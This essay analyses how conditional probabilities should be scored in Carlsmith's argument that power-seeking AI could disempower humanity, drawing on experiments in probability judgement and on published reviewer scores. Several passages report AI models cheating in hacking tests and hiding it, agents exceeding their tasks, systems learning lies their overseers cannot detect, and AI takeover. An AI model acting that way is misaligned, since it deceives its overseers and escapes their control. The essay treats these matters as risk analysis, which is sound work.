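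Developers who deploy an alarming system because a rival is about to do so still see an advantage in it, so the system is attractive in Carlsmith's sense, and their behaviour is a reason to raise the probabilities at steps 3 and 4. An accidental escape is not attractive in that sense, so it is no reason to raise step 3, which compares safe systems with dangerous but attractive ones.

The wording of step 4 covers any deployed APS system, whether or not it is attractive to deploy. If step 3 is true, the possibility of an escape raises the probability of step 4. If step 3 is false, the product of the six probabilities leaves out any catastrophe that begins with an escape.

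### Evidence from 2026

Developers already release systems that misbehave. In 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. The models had to find a hidden "flag" in hacking exercises, and the institute counted any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, its GPT-5.6-Sol in 12.6%, and Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. CyberScoop adds that the models often failed to acknowledge what they had done, and that fewer than half described it as wrong when a user challenged them.

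*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation group METR, also lists 44 incidents outside such tests in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and tried to hide something.

This evidence bears mostly on step 4, where it supports Carlsmith's view that people will use AI with known faults if it is useful enough. The support is limited because a company that tolerates an agent cheating at an exercise may not tolerate one that could do a trillion dollars of damage. METR's catalogue also can't show how common such behaviour is, because it has no count of the times agents behaved well.

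Neither the AISI results nor the METR catalogue establishes step 3. A model can break the rules of an exercise without seeking power over people or being an APS system. More importantly, step 3 is a comparison, and a faulty product on the market doesn't show how hard it would have been to build a sound one. The developer may have tried and failed to fix the fault, or may not have thought it worth fixing. AISI's researchers found no link between cheating and capability, and they suspect that training methods are the cause. That would count against step 3 if an easy change in training would remove the problem, but in favour of it if the methods that make models useful also make them cheat. The measured rates of cheating are consistent with either explanation.

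Good behaviour by current models wouldn't refute the step either. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". This is consistent with its title, because methods that work on today's models may fail on systems that outperform the best humans and can tell when somebody is testing them.

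### Step 5: disempowerment

At step 5, the scorer must assume that power-seeking AI systems have done more than a trillion dollars of damage. This could have happened in two ways. The damage could come from failures that people survive and can learn from, either a single disaster or many smaller incidents over several years. Or the first failure large enough to count could be the takeover itself, which would leave nobody a chance to respond.

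Let q be the share of step-4 worlds in which there is no chance to respond, and r the probability of disempowerment where there is one. If disempowerment is certain without a chance to respond, then

P(S5 | S1 to S4) = q + (1 − q) × r

The table gives the result for some invented values.

| Share of worlds with no chance to respond (q) | r = 10% | r = 25% | r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 40% | 60% |
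| 50% | 55% | 63% | 75% |
| 80% | 82% | 85% | 90% |

Carlsmith's 40% fits several pairs of values, such as 20% and 25%. When q is 80%, even great confidence in humanity's ability to respond makes little difference to the result.

Soares thinks q is high. He argues that few AI systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but not of killing everyone. In his view, a small improvement in the quality of thinking can produce a sudden jump in what a system can do. He says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. If AI developers cross a gap like that in a weekend, they will pass straight through the range in which a system could cause a disaster but couldn't kill everyone.

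Carlsmith was not convinced that abilities generally jump like this. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took years of improvement before one could cross the Atlantic. But he said he was sympathetic to Soares's point about the narrow range, and had been thinking about revising his probability for step 5 to reflect a greater correlation between trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment. He had used a similar argument against Aschenbrenner, who hoped that a frightening failure would lead to a moratorium. Carlsmith replied that a system able to scare the world into a moratorium, but unable to take over, might occupy "a narrow band".

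The wording of step 4 weakens Soares's argument somewhat. The trillion dollars is the total damage from all misaligned APS systems, so a hundred separate failures costing $10 billion each would reach it, even if none of the systems were close to being able to kill everyone. For comparison, Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. Soares said he would be happy to use a threshold of $10 trillion, but that could also be a total across many failures. His argument works best if the damage comes from one system, or from a few released at about the same time.

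### Whether warning shots lead to correction

Carlsmith expects a serious "warning shot", his term for an early failure that people notice and correct, to set off product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. Nuclear accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. Carlsmith told Soares that if an AI system crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anybody could stop it, he could readily imagine bans on research and threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed this might be enough, but thought an AI was very unlikely to fail in just that way.

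Soares expects almost no response to smaller disasters. He calls Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics, and predicts that governments still won't end gain-of-function research, even though its benefits are dubious and only a handful of academics defend it. AI has far richer defenders than that research does. Carlsmith found this example "fairly compelling", but cited the strong reactions to the accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as counterexamples.

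Carlsmith's report gives further reasons why warnings may not be enough. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they can't detect. Warnings may also become rarer as systems become more capable, because a system that can predict when people will catch it will misbehave less often where they can see it, and this would look like progress. And some developers will continue whatever happens, just as emissions continued after scientific consensus on climate change began to form in the 1980s.

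A scorer who takes step 4 as given should view this dispute differently. In Carlsmith's account, a trillion-dollar failure usually follows smaller ones that people handled badly. The scorer therefore can't assume that the society has an average record of responding to danger, because it has already missed several chances. That should raise the probability for step 5, though not necessarily to near 100%, since people sometimes respond to a disaster on a new scale after ignoring smaller ones.

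There is also a reason to lower the probability. A capable system with long-term goals would avoid an attempt that was likely to fail, so if people have seen power-seeking and survived it, the systems responsible were probably weak or impatient, and therefore easier to stop. This offers little reassurance if stronger systems are still waiting to act.

Aschenbrenner makes the main argument for successful correction. He expects a misaligned APS system to face many rivals, including other AI systems that people can direct against it, as competition now restrains powerful companies and countries. Defensive programs could block its hacking, and the navy could intercept its shipments of computer chips. He doubts that many different systems would all be misaligned in the same way.

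Carlsmith answered that the AI systems might well be misaligned, because nobody had worked out how to align them. If step 3 holds, safe APS systems are much harder to build, so a scorer can't assume that defenders will have plenty of them. Defenders would have to depend on weaker AI, or on misaligned systems that they hope to keep under control. Competition among misaligned systems wouldn't necessarily help people either, since humans compete with one another and chimpanzees are still at their mercy. Aschenbrenner's argument about chips doesn't require aligned AI, so step 3 weakens it less, although Carlsmith doubted that governments would recognise the danger and act in time.

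On balance, the earlier steps should raise the probability of step 5 well above its probability in a randomly chosen world. Whether it should be nearer 40% or 90% depends mostly on how often the first major failure leaves people no chance to recover. Nobody has evidence that settles this.

### Step 6: catastrophe

Finally, the scorer must imagine that AI systems have permanently disempowered more or less all of humanity, without anyone intending it. Some versions of this are easy to judge, such as one in which the systems have killed everyone, but others are harder. The reviewer in the second copy of Open Philanthropy's questionnaire found it difficult to say which outcomes would count as disempowerment. Carlsmith replied that he would include a future in which nobody persecutes humans but they lack the resources and opportunities to pursue their own ends. A scorer who imagines that future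 may well give a lower probability than one who imagines extinction.

Carlsmith gave step 6 a probability of 95%, and Aschenbrenner gave it 50%. One of Aschenbrenner's reasons is explicitly about conditioning. He thinks people would fight hard against a system with terrible goals and would probably win, so an AI that does end up in control is more likely to be one that people didn't much mind. He imagines a system that maximises economic output and neglects opera, and compares its rule to a victory for a political party one dislikes. His assumption that correction is easy therefore lowers his number at step 5, by making disempowerment less likely, and also at step 6, by making the remaining cases milder.

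Carlsmith disagrees. He believes that in most worlds where the first five steps are all true, people wanted to stop what was happening and couldn't. If so, their failure to stop it isn't evidence that the AI's goals were mild.

Aschenbrenner's other reason, which doesn't involve conditioning, is that an AI might have better values than people do. Evolution is a crude process and still produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, so he sees no reason why training an AI couldn't do the same. He therefore takes "a 50% haircut" on the probability that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. He also says he mostly left the mild cases out when he scored step 5, which suggests that his 50% at step 6 comes largely from this argument about values.

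Carlsmith rejects the argument. He doesn't expect every intelligent system to arrive at the same values, and he thinks that what we consider good values is closely tied to what humans happen to care about. A program designed to lose at chess wouldn't discover that it ought to win as it became more intelligent. He also suspects that Aschenbrenner has a low opinion of where humanity is heading without AI, which would make losing that future seem less bad.

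Someone can therefore give step 6 a low number even if they have conditioned correctly on the earlier steps. Suppose two people accept Carlsmith's first five numbers, and with them the 5.4% chance of disempowerment. One puts step 6 at 95%, and the other puts it at 50% because they think the AI's values may be as good as ours. Their final figures are 5.1% and 2.7%, although they agree on how likely disempowerment is and differ only about how bad it would be.

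## Why people give unconditional numbers when asked for conditional ones

A scorer can reason well about AI and still give a bad number by answering the wrong question. *Williamson on indicatives and suppositional heuristics* quotes a footnote by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote that two people arguing about "If p, will q?" without knowing whether p is true are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge and arguing on that basis". Psychologists call this the Ramsey test. To apply it at step 4 of Carlsmith's argument, a scorer supposes that APS systems are feasible, that the incentives are strong and that alignment is hard, adjusts their other beliefs to fit, and then judges how likely trillion-dollar failures are.

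There are at least four ways to get this wrong. The scorer can:

- ignore the condition and give the unconditional probability
- start from the unconditional probability and adjust it too little
- report the joint probability of the step and its conditions
- assume the latest step but forget the ones before it.

The next table applies the first three to the two invented examples from earlier, in which the first step has a 40% chance. In one, the first step is that alignment is hard, and the second is a serious failure. In the other, the first step is that a system is misaligned, and the second is its deployment.

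| Answer given at the second step | Serious failure, after hard alignment | Deployment, after misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability (correct) | 65%, so the product is 26% | 50%, so the product is 20% |
| Unconditional probability | 29%, so the product is 11.6% | 70%, so the product is 28% |
| Halfway between the two | 47%, so the product is 18.8% | 60%, so the product is 24% |
| Joint probability | 26%, so the product is 10.4% | 20%, so the product is 8% |

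Ignoring the condition or adjusting too little for it can make the product too low or too high. Reporting the joint probability makes the product too low unless the earlier steps are certain, because the chance of those steps is counted twice.

### Ignoring the condition

Fox and Levav (2004), in *Partition–Edit–Count*, gave puzzles to business students who had recently studied conditional probability. In one, a regulator is about to announce which of three cancer drugs, A, B and C, works best, and a laboratory has already found that A works better than C. The students had to give the probability that A is the best of the three. The correct answer is 2/3, because three of the six possible rankings put A above C, and A comes first in two of those three.

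Most of the 129 students answered 1/2. They ruled out C and treated A and B as equally likely, which uses only part of the information in the laboratory's finding. About 12% answered 1/3, which is the probability without the finding.

Students also gave unconditional answers to other puzzles. The researchers told some students in another group of 122 that a man has two children who are not both girls, and asked for the probability that both are boys. The correct answer is 1/3, but 24% of them gave the unconditional probability, 1/4. In a puzzle about drawing a two-sided coloured card from a hat, 35% of the students who saw one version gave the unconditional answer.

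Fox and Levav think people solve such puzzles by dividing the possibilities into equally likely cases, discarding the cases that the new information rules out, and counting the rest. On this account, students who give the unconditional answer have skipped the second step. In all three puzzles, though, the event can happen only if the condition holds (if both children are boys, they aren't both girls), so the unconditional and joint probabilities are equal, as they are for nested steps. A student who answered 1/4 may therefore have ignored the condition or worked out the joint probability, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

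People may be more likely to take a condition into account when they can see it. In one card game, the experimenter dealt two cards to the player and three to himself from a deck of five containing one ace. He looked at his own cards, identified two that were not the ace, and asked the player how likely it was that he, the experimenter, held the ace. When he turned the two cards face up, 66% of players left them out of their count and answered 1/3. When he only pointed at them, 48% did. Leaving them out is a mistake in this game, because he could always find two such cards, so identifying them didn't change the 60% chance that he held the ace. Someone scoring an AI argument has only a few words, or a vertical bar and some numbers, as a reminder of what to assume. This plausibly makes the condition easier to ignore, but the experiment didn't test that.

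### Adjusting too little

Unlike puzzles about cards and children, questions about the future of AI don't have countable cases. In *Naive Probability*, Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2014) studied events that can happen only once, asking 43 people online about 12 pairs of events. For each pair, A and B, participants estimated the probability of A, of B given A, of B, and of A given B, in that order. For example, they estimated how likely terrorism was to fall substantially over the next ten years, assuming that terrorists would use a nuclear weapon in that time.

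The researchers propose that people treat the condition as one more piece of evidence about B. On this account, people start with a rough sense of how likely B is and move it up or down by one step, which the researchers set at about 12.5 percentage points. This rule fitted 63% of the conditional estimates, while Bayes's theorem, the formula that links the conditional probabilities in the two directions, fitted 41%. Some estimates fitted both.

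The average estimate was 39% for B and 35% for B given A. Even for the pairs where an earlier panel had judged that A makes B more likely, the average was slightly lower for B given A (39%) than for B (43%). The participants may have disagreed with the panel, but 42 of the 43 gave at least one set of answers that broke the rules of probability, and this happened on 24% of trials overall.

The experiment supports the idea that conditional estimates stay close to unconditional ones. It can't show that they stay *too* close, because nobody knows the correct probability of a fall in terrorism after a nuclear attack. The researchers also used a generous criterion, counting any answer within 12.5 points of the predicted one as a one-notch adjustment, even if it was identical to the unconditional estimate or about 25 points away from it.

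Response times give some further support. Participants took about 12 seconds to estimate B given A and then only 8 to estimate B, compared with 10 for A. Khemlani and colleagues infer that people had already estimated B while working out the conditional answer. But the questions always came in the same order, so participants may have been faster on B only because they had just been thinking about the topic.

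A one-notch adjustment would be far too small for parts of Carlsmith's argument. If his steps are fully nested, step 4 has an unconditional probability of 13.5% and a conditional probability of 65%, a difference of more than 50 points. A scorer who started at 13.5% and moved up by 12.5 points would answer 26%, which would lower the final figure from 5.1% to 2.1%. Moving up by 25 points would give a final figure of 3.0%. Making the one-notch adjustment at both step 4 and step 5 would give 0.9%.

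These figures show how much the error would matter, but there is no proof that anyone has made it. Carlsmith and his reviewers thought for much longer than 12 seconds and wrote down their reasons, which may have made the error less likely. But expertise may help less than one would hope. Khemlani and colleagues asked 30 cognitive scientists who had published on probability how the probabilities of A and B limit the probability of B given A, and only a handful knew.

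### Reporting the joint probability

By definition, a conditional probability is the joint probability divided by the probability of the condition. Someone who calculated it this way but forgot to divide would report the joint probability. Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009) tested whether people do this calculation in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*.

They showed 45 Princeton students sets of 20 coloured shapes, flashing each set on a screen four times for one second so that nobody could count. After each set they asked one question, such as how likely a randomly chosen shape was to be red, to be a red square, or to be square assuming it was red. Each set came up again later with a different question, but the students apparently didn't notice. The table gives the average answers.

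| Correct conditional probability | Conditional estimate | Joint estimate | Joint estimate divided by estimate for the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 35% | 19% | 70% |
| 67% | 63% | 50% | 93% |
| 89% | 82% | 80% | 103% |

The students' conditional estimates were quite accurate, and much more so than those obtained by division, which average more than 100% in the last row. A second experiment with 45 other students gave nearly the same results. So people don't seem to reach a conditional probability by dividing, and they don't confuse it with the joint probability when both describe something they have just seen.

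The results for future events looked different. Zhao and colleagues asked 557 people online about 12 pairs of events, such as humans walking on Mars by 2050 and NASA merging with the European Space Agency by 2030. Each person answered only one question about each pair. On average, they gave 43% for both events happening and 45% for the first event assuming the second happened, as though the two questions meant the same thing.

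People's other answers suggest that this happened because their joint estimates were too high, rather than because they gave the joint probability when asked for the conditional one. On average, they put the probability of the condition at 46%. They put the probability of the condition with the other event at 43%, and without it at 42%. These two should add up to 46%, but they add up to 85%. If the 46% and the conditional estimate of 45% are about right, the joint probability should be about 21%. Khemlani and colleagues found a possible cause in another experiment, where people often estimated the probability of two events together by roughly averaging the separate probabilities. For example, participants put the chance of millions of people living past 100 at 19%, and the chance of an end to the shortage of replacement organs at 52%. They put the chance of both at 22%, which is impossible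 because two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

Research on "if" sentences also gives reason to doubt that people make this mistake. *New normative standards of conditional reasoning and the dual-source model* found that adults judge the probability of an everyday sentence of the form "if p then q" by the probability of q given p, not the probability of both. Answers that match the joint probability seem to come mainly from people new to the task judging very simple sentences. According to *People Like Logical Truth*, young children often treat "if p then q" as "p and q", but this becomes less common with age.

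A forecaster who reports a joint probability when asked for a conditional one is more likely to have missed that the question is conditional than to have misunderstood what "given" means. For example, "This power-seeking disempowers humanity by 2070" can be true only if the power-seeking occurs, so someone who estimates the probability that the sentence is true will give the joint probability.

### Assuming only the latest step

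In the experiments described so far, people had to assume one thing at a time. None tested what happens when a scorer must assume three or five things, so the idea that people keep only the latest assumption in mind is conjecture.

There are reasons to expect people to leave out conditions when they estimate a probability. Khemlani and colleagues point out that the number of possible combinations doubles with each added event, from four for two events to 64 for six, so people can reason carefully only about small problems. Their theory also holds that people use as little evidence as they can when they estimate a probability. In Carlsmith's argument, the step just before is the easiest evidence to use, because the wording of steps 5 and 6 refers back to it.

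Forgetting earlier steps matters less when the latest step implies them. Step 5 implies steps 1 and 4, so the only conditions someone assuming step 5 can forget are strong incentives and hard alignment. Forgetting that alignment was hard could still affect the estimate for step 6, for instance by making it easier to imagine an AI that took power but has tolerable goals.

At step 4, assuming the latest step implies much less about the earlier ones, because step 3 is not part of that chain. Suppose a scorer remembers the assumptions about alignment and incentives but forgets to assume that the systems are feasible. If those two assumptions don't change the probability of feasibility, it remains 65%, and there can be no failures in the other 35% of cases. The answer at step 4 then falls from 65% to about 42%, and the final figure from 5.1% to 3.3%.

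### The effect of wording and layout

Small changes in wording had large effects on the business students' answers. When Fox and Levav said that at least one of a man's two children was a boy and asked about "the other child", only 3% answered correctly. When they said that the children were not both girls and asked whether both were boys, 31% did. But the second wording also raised the share who gave the unconditional 1/4, from 3% to 24%. It made the four combinations of children easier to see, which helped the students who then discarded the one that had been ruled out and misled those who didn't.

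The wording of a question can also suggest a starting probability. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Fox and Rottenstreich compared two ways of asking about next week's weather. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day suggests two possibilities and draws answers towards 1/2. Asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities and draws answers towards 1/7. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, reproduced most of the results but found weaker effects.

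Something similar could happen at step 5. The question "Will AI disempower humanity by 2070?" brings to mind all the ways the next few decades might go, and disempowerment is only one of them. If people are instead asked "AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. Do people regain control?", they think of two outcomes. This wording makes the condition harder to miss, but it may also pull the answer towards 50% for no good reason.

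The layout of the questions also matters. Evans, Thompson and Over (2015), in *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning*, gave 46 Canadian students 48 "if" statements, one of which linked wider use of sunscreen to a fall in skin cancer. Half the students rated the "if" statements in one list and the separate events in another. The other half saw each "if" statement with two related claims, laid out as an argument under the headings "Given" and "Therefore".

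The researchers then checked whether each student's numbers could all be true together. If someone thinks a paper has a 50% chance of going to a certain journal, and an 80% chance of acceptance if it goes there, its overall chance of acceptance must lie between 40% and 90%. Students' estimates for the conclusion fell within the permitted range 62% of the time when they saw the statements together, and 51% when they rated them separately. The ranges are often wide, so many random answers would also fall inside them. The first group beat guessing by 9 percentage points, and the second by less than 2.

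This suggests that people are more likely to give consistent numbers when they can see how the claims are connected. The improvement was modest, and the students who saw the arguments also rated each "if" statement four times instead of once, so practice may explain part of it. The study didn't test chains of steps, and it measured consistency, not accuracy. But it gives some reason to worry about a forecaster who scores each step on a separate page, or who multiplies probabilities from separate surveys.

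### Assumptions the scorer doesn't believe

Some of the steps may seem unlikely to the person who has to assume them. Evans and colleagues say that reasoning from an assumption takes effort and depends on working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once. In their example, the premises are that the environment will be safer if Britain builds more nuclear power plants, and that Britain will build more. Many people refuse to conclude that the environment will be safer, although this follows from the premises, because they don't believe the first one. Strict instructions to assume the premises reduce this effect. But in an earlier experiment that Evans and colleagues cite, only the students with higher cognitive ability managed to set their beliefs aside when told to.

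Carlsmith's estimates imply only a 5.4% chance that all the assumptions behind step 6 are true, so at that step he must reason about a world he considers very unlikely. Someone who puts alignment difficulty at 10% instead of 40%, but otherwise agrees with him, must reason from assumptions they consider only 5.2% likely at step 4 and 1.4% likely at step 6.

If implausible assumptions are harder to keep in mind, sceptics will make these mistakes more often than people who are already worried. A sceptic's doubts about alignment difficulty would rightly lower the number at step 3, but would also wrongly lower the later numbers. Part of the gap between sceptics' final figures and everyone else's would then come from the method rather than from disagreement about AI. This is a guess, but it fits what happened with the nuclear power argument.

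### Restatements that drop the conditions

Someone who reads only the abstract of Carlsmith's report may never see the conditions. The abstract presents the six steps as things that will happen "by 2070", which sounds like a request for six unconditional forecasts. The vertical bars that mark conditional probabilities appear only in the report itself.

Thorstad lists the six steps without their conditions. This is enough for his purpose, because a critic needs only to show that one of the claims lacks support. But a reader who assigns probabilities to the steps as listed may give unconditional numbers where conditional ones are needed.

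The list still refers to the conditions indirectly, with "such misaligned systems" in step 4, "this problem" in step 5 and "such disempowerment" in step 6. "Such disempowerment" sounds like something that has already happened, so most people would probably condition on it without trying. But a reader could easily give an unconditional number at step 4, and that mistake alone would reduce Carlsmith's figure to 1.1%.

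Restating a step can also weaken the assumption a scorer makes when estimating the next one. Thorstad's version of step 3 compares "aligned" systems with "misaligned" ones. He observes that an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned on a broad definition. But Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that would seek power over people. A scorer who is thinking of the green-tea system at step 4 has little reason to raise the probability of trillion-dollar failures, even if they remember to assume step 3.

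## What the published scores of Carlsmith's steps show

Carlsmith has published two sets of scores that other people gave his six steps. Readers can check these for unconditional answers from real forecasters who had read the argument and spent some time on it.

### Two rounds of scoring

For the first set, Open Philanthropy invited people to review a draft of the report. Carlsmith's post *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* links to 12 of these reviews. A thirteenth reviewer, an academic economist, kept theirs private. The reviews range from August 2021, the date on Aschenbrenner's, to July 2023, when Carlsmith added the last one, by Ben Levinstein.

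The second set comes from 21 superforecasters, whom the company Good Judgment selected for their strong records on short-range questions. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the work. The forecasters appear in the published scores only by number, with ten labelled "AI experts" and eleven "non-experts". Each scored the steps alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another as a team, and where other superforecasters added their own judgements. It reopened the questions in May 2023 for a final round of changes, then took the median of everyone's latest answers. Carlsmith's public spreadsheet has individual scores only for 2022.

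The superforecasters' questions listed every earlier step as a condition. Step 4, for example, begins "By 2070, and conditional on TIMELINES, INCENTIVES, and ALIGNMENT DIFFICULTY above", and step 6 lists all five earlier steps. The invited reviewers' form used the same wording, although Soares sent free-form comments instead. Anyone who gave an unconditional number therefore did so despite the instructions. But the form gave only the labels of the earlier steps, so scorers had to remember what each one meant.

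After giving the six scores, reviewers use the same form to estimate the chance that all six steps come true by 2070 and end in catastrophe, which is what the product of the six scores should measure. Just before this question, the form shows Carlsmith's own six numbers and his 5% result. The superforecasters' form was very similar, so they probably saw the 5% there too, and they had the report in any case.

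### Multiplying the scores again

If a scorer forgot some of the conditions but then judged the overall probability directly, the product of their scores should differ from their stated overall probability. Anyone can check for a difference by multiplying the published scores and comparing the result with that probability.

Nine of the invited reviewers gave a number for all six steps. For eight of them, the product of those numbers is close to the overall probability they stated. The largest difference among these eight, in percentage points, is Levinstein's, with a product of 11.4% and a stated figure of 12%. Of the 21 superforecasters, 13 stated a figure that matches their product, allowing for rounding. Another wrote "Less than 1%", which is compatible with a product of 0.01%, and one skipped step 3, so has no product. The other six stated figures that don't match their products.

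The table shows the most informative cases, including two in which the figures agree.

| Scorer | Scores for steps 1 to 6 (%) | Product | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77, 90, 75, 90, 95, 98 | 44% | 65% |
| Garfinkel | 30, 80, 15, 50, 30, 75 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Soares | 85, 100, 90, 95, 95, 100 | 69% | More than 77% |
| AI Expert 4 | 67.5, 72, 70, 7, 5, 6 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI Expert 6 | 9, 95, 50, 2, 50, 95 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
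| AI Expert 9 | 90, 80, 95, 40, 15, 10 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 60, 95, 50, 50, 20, 98 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 85, 95, 100, 100, 20, 99 | 16% | 12% |
| Non-expert 10 | 90, 82, 10, 3, 0.5, 20 | 0.0002% | "20% or around 0%" |

### What a match can hide

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, filled in the second copy of the questionnaire quoted earlier. His overall probability matches the product of his answers for the individual steps only because he multiplied them to get it. When asked for the overall figure, he wrote, "My answers imply a probability of .4%." In a comment under Carlsmith's post, he added that the result had surprised him and that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. That direct estimate is about five times the product, but the spreadsheet doesn't include it.

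Garfinkel was sympathetic to the idea that the number of steps had biased his answer downwards, though he also thought the argument might really require many things to be true. He found steps 4 and 5 hard to score separately. A trillion dollars of damage could come from a financial crash, a laboratory leak or costly political unrest, and these suggest very different kinds of misalignment. He would rather have skipped step 4 and estimated disempowerment directly.

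That alone probably doesn't explain the gap. His scores for steps 4 and 5 imply a 15% chance of disempowerment given the first three steps. To reach 2% overall by changing only those two scores, he would have to raise that chance to 74%. If he spread the increase evenly over steps 3, 4 and 5, his scores would rise from 15%, 50% and 30% to about 26%, 85% and 51%. If the 2% was right, he had underestimated either several steps substantially or one step by a factor of about five. But the 2% may itself have been a loose guess, since he didn't say how he would have arrived at it.

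AI Expert 6's figures also match, but they could contain a much larger error. This forecaster's first three scores multiply to 4.3%, and the fourth is 2%. Suppose the 2% was the unconditional probability of high-impact failures, and that such failures can't happen unless the first three steps hold. The conditional probability would then be 2 divided by 4.3, or 47%, and the final figure would be about 1% instead of 0.04%. Nothing published shows that Expert 6 made this mistake, and somebody who expects developers to be very careful could have meant 2% as the conditional probability. The product would match the stated figure either way, because Expert 6 almost certainly got the 0.04% by multiplying.

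Most of the other matches probably came about in the same way. AI Expert 8, for instance, stated an overall probability of 0.000002%, which is the product of that forecaster's scores after rounding. Anyone is unlikely to reach a number like that by intuition. People who simply multiplied gave no separate direct estimate to compare with the product, so we can't infer from a match whether they conditioned correctly.

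### Disagreements among the reviewers

A mismatch is more informative, but it has several possible causes. The scorer may have given unconditional probabilities, or counted catastrophes in which one of the steps fails, which the question excludes. They may also have made an arithmetic mistake or changed one answer without updating the others.

Multiplying the scores one step at a time can help locate a mismatch between them and the stated overall figure. The probability that all six steps hold can't be higher than the probability that the first three or four do. If the running product falls below the overall figure at some step, either the score for that step or an earlier one is too low, or the overall figure covers more than the six steps.

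For Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, this happens at step 3. His first three scores multiply to 52%, so the total would stay below his stated 65% even if he had given 100% to each of the last three steps. Forgetting to condition at steps 4 to 6 therefore can't fully explain the gap. He must also have thought that one of his first three scores was too low, or have included catastrophes in which alignment wasn't especially hard.

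Kokotajlo commented under Carlsmith's post that his real view was somewhat more pessimistic than the product of his scores, for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy. So he seems to have corrected the total but not the individual scores. This may have improved his overall figure, but it defeats part of the purpose of splitting up the argument. If his first two scores are right, the last four must multiply to 94% instead of 63% to match his overall figure, and readers can't tell from the numbers which of the four he would raise.

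Soares scored the argument twice. He first used the three-step version from Carlsmith's appendix, giving the steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He later predicted that his numbers for the six-step version would give a lower result. He chose some quickly, to the nearest 5%, and got 69%. He took the lower result as a sign that he had not fully allowed for the connections between the steps. He also said that his actual probability was higher, partly because some catastrophes fall outside Carlsmith's steps.

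The difference comes from two parts that both versions cover. The first is alignment difficulty, which Soares scored at 95% in the short version and 90% in the six-step version. Only the six-step version assumes strong incentives when it asks about this, but he considered strong incentives certain, so his two answers should be equal. The second is everything from deployment to catastrophe. He gave this 95% as the last step of the short version, while his scores for steps 4 to 6 of the longer one multiply to 90%.

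Both differences are about 5 points, and he was rounding to the nearest 5. Suppose he believed the probability was 92.5% for alignment difficulty and 97.4% for each of steps 4 and 5. The 92.5% could round to either 90% or 95%. Each 97.4% would round to 95%, and so would their product, 94.9%. These beliefs give an overall probability of 75%, but rounding could produce both of his results from them. Soares may be right about his own mistake, but the gap between 69% and 77% isn't good evidence for it.

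The reviewer listed as Anonymous 2, an academic computer scientist, gave step 6 a probability far below 0.1%. Taken literally, this means they were more than 99.9% sure that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith marked the answer in his spreadsheet as a possible misinterpretation. Anonymous 2 may instead have given the probability that disempowerment happens and is a catastrophe. They had put the probability of disempowerment far below 1%, so their number for this would naturally be very small too.

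The wording of step 6 makes an unconditional answer there unlikely, so this reviewer may be an exception. We can't check this by multiplying the scores, because Anonymous 2 gave no number for step 3 and answered most of the other steps with limits such as "less than". Their overall figure, under 0.001%, is compatible with either conditional or unconditional answers.

### Disagreements among the superforecasters

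AI Expert 4's scores are the most likely in either set to be unconditional. Their product is 0.007%, while the stated overall figure is 5%, about 700 times higher. The running product drops from 34% after step 3 to 2.4% after step 4, so step 4 is the first place to look for an explanation of the gap.

Expert 4 gave the last three steps 7%, 5% and 6%, which make much more sense as unconditional probabilities than as conditional ones. If they are unconditional, the chance of serious failures is 7%, the chance of disempowerment is 5%, and the chance of catastrophe is about the same, which agrees with the stated 5%. As conditional probabilities, they would strangely imply that trillion-dollar failures are unlikely even if alignment is hard, that these failures rarely lead to disempowerment, and that disempowerment is rarely a catastrophe.

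If that reading is right, one can recover the approximate conditional numbers. Step 4 would be 7 divided by 34, or about 21%. Step 5 would be 5 divided by 7, or about 71%, and step 6 would be close to 100%. The chain rule then gives

34% × 21% × 71% × 100% ≈ 5%

The unconditional reading doesn't fit perfectly, because a catastrophe that requires disempowerment can't have a 6% chance if disempowerment has only a 5% chance. But a one-point error is easy to make in rough judgements. Expert 4 may instead have meant the scores to be conditional and taken the 5% from Carlsmith, but this wouldn't explain why Expert 4 gave nearly the same answer to three such different questions. Expert 4 declined to make the review public, so the unconditional reading is an inference from six numbers.

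The case of AI Expert 9 is less clear. The product of the scores is 0.4%, but the stated overall probability is 15%. If the last three scores, 40%, 15% and 10%, are unconditional, the overall probability should be 10%, which is much closer to the stated figure but still doesn't match it. Expert 9 may have repeated the 15% score for disempowerment, but this would mean ignoring the doubt expressed at step 6.

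Non-expert 10 may have made the opposite mistake. This forecaster gave an overall figure of "20% or around 0%" and a score of 20% for step 6. The product of the step scores, 0.0002%, fits "around 0%". The 20% may be the conditional probability of catastrophe given disempowerment, repeated where the form asked for the joint probability of all six steps. If so, the two answers reflect two readings of the last question and aren't evidence about whether the step scores are unconditional.

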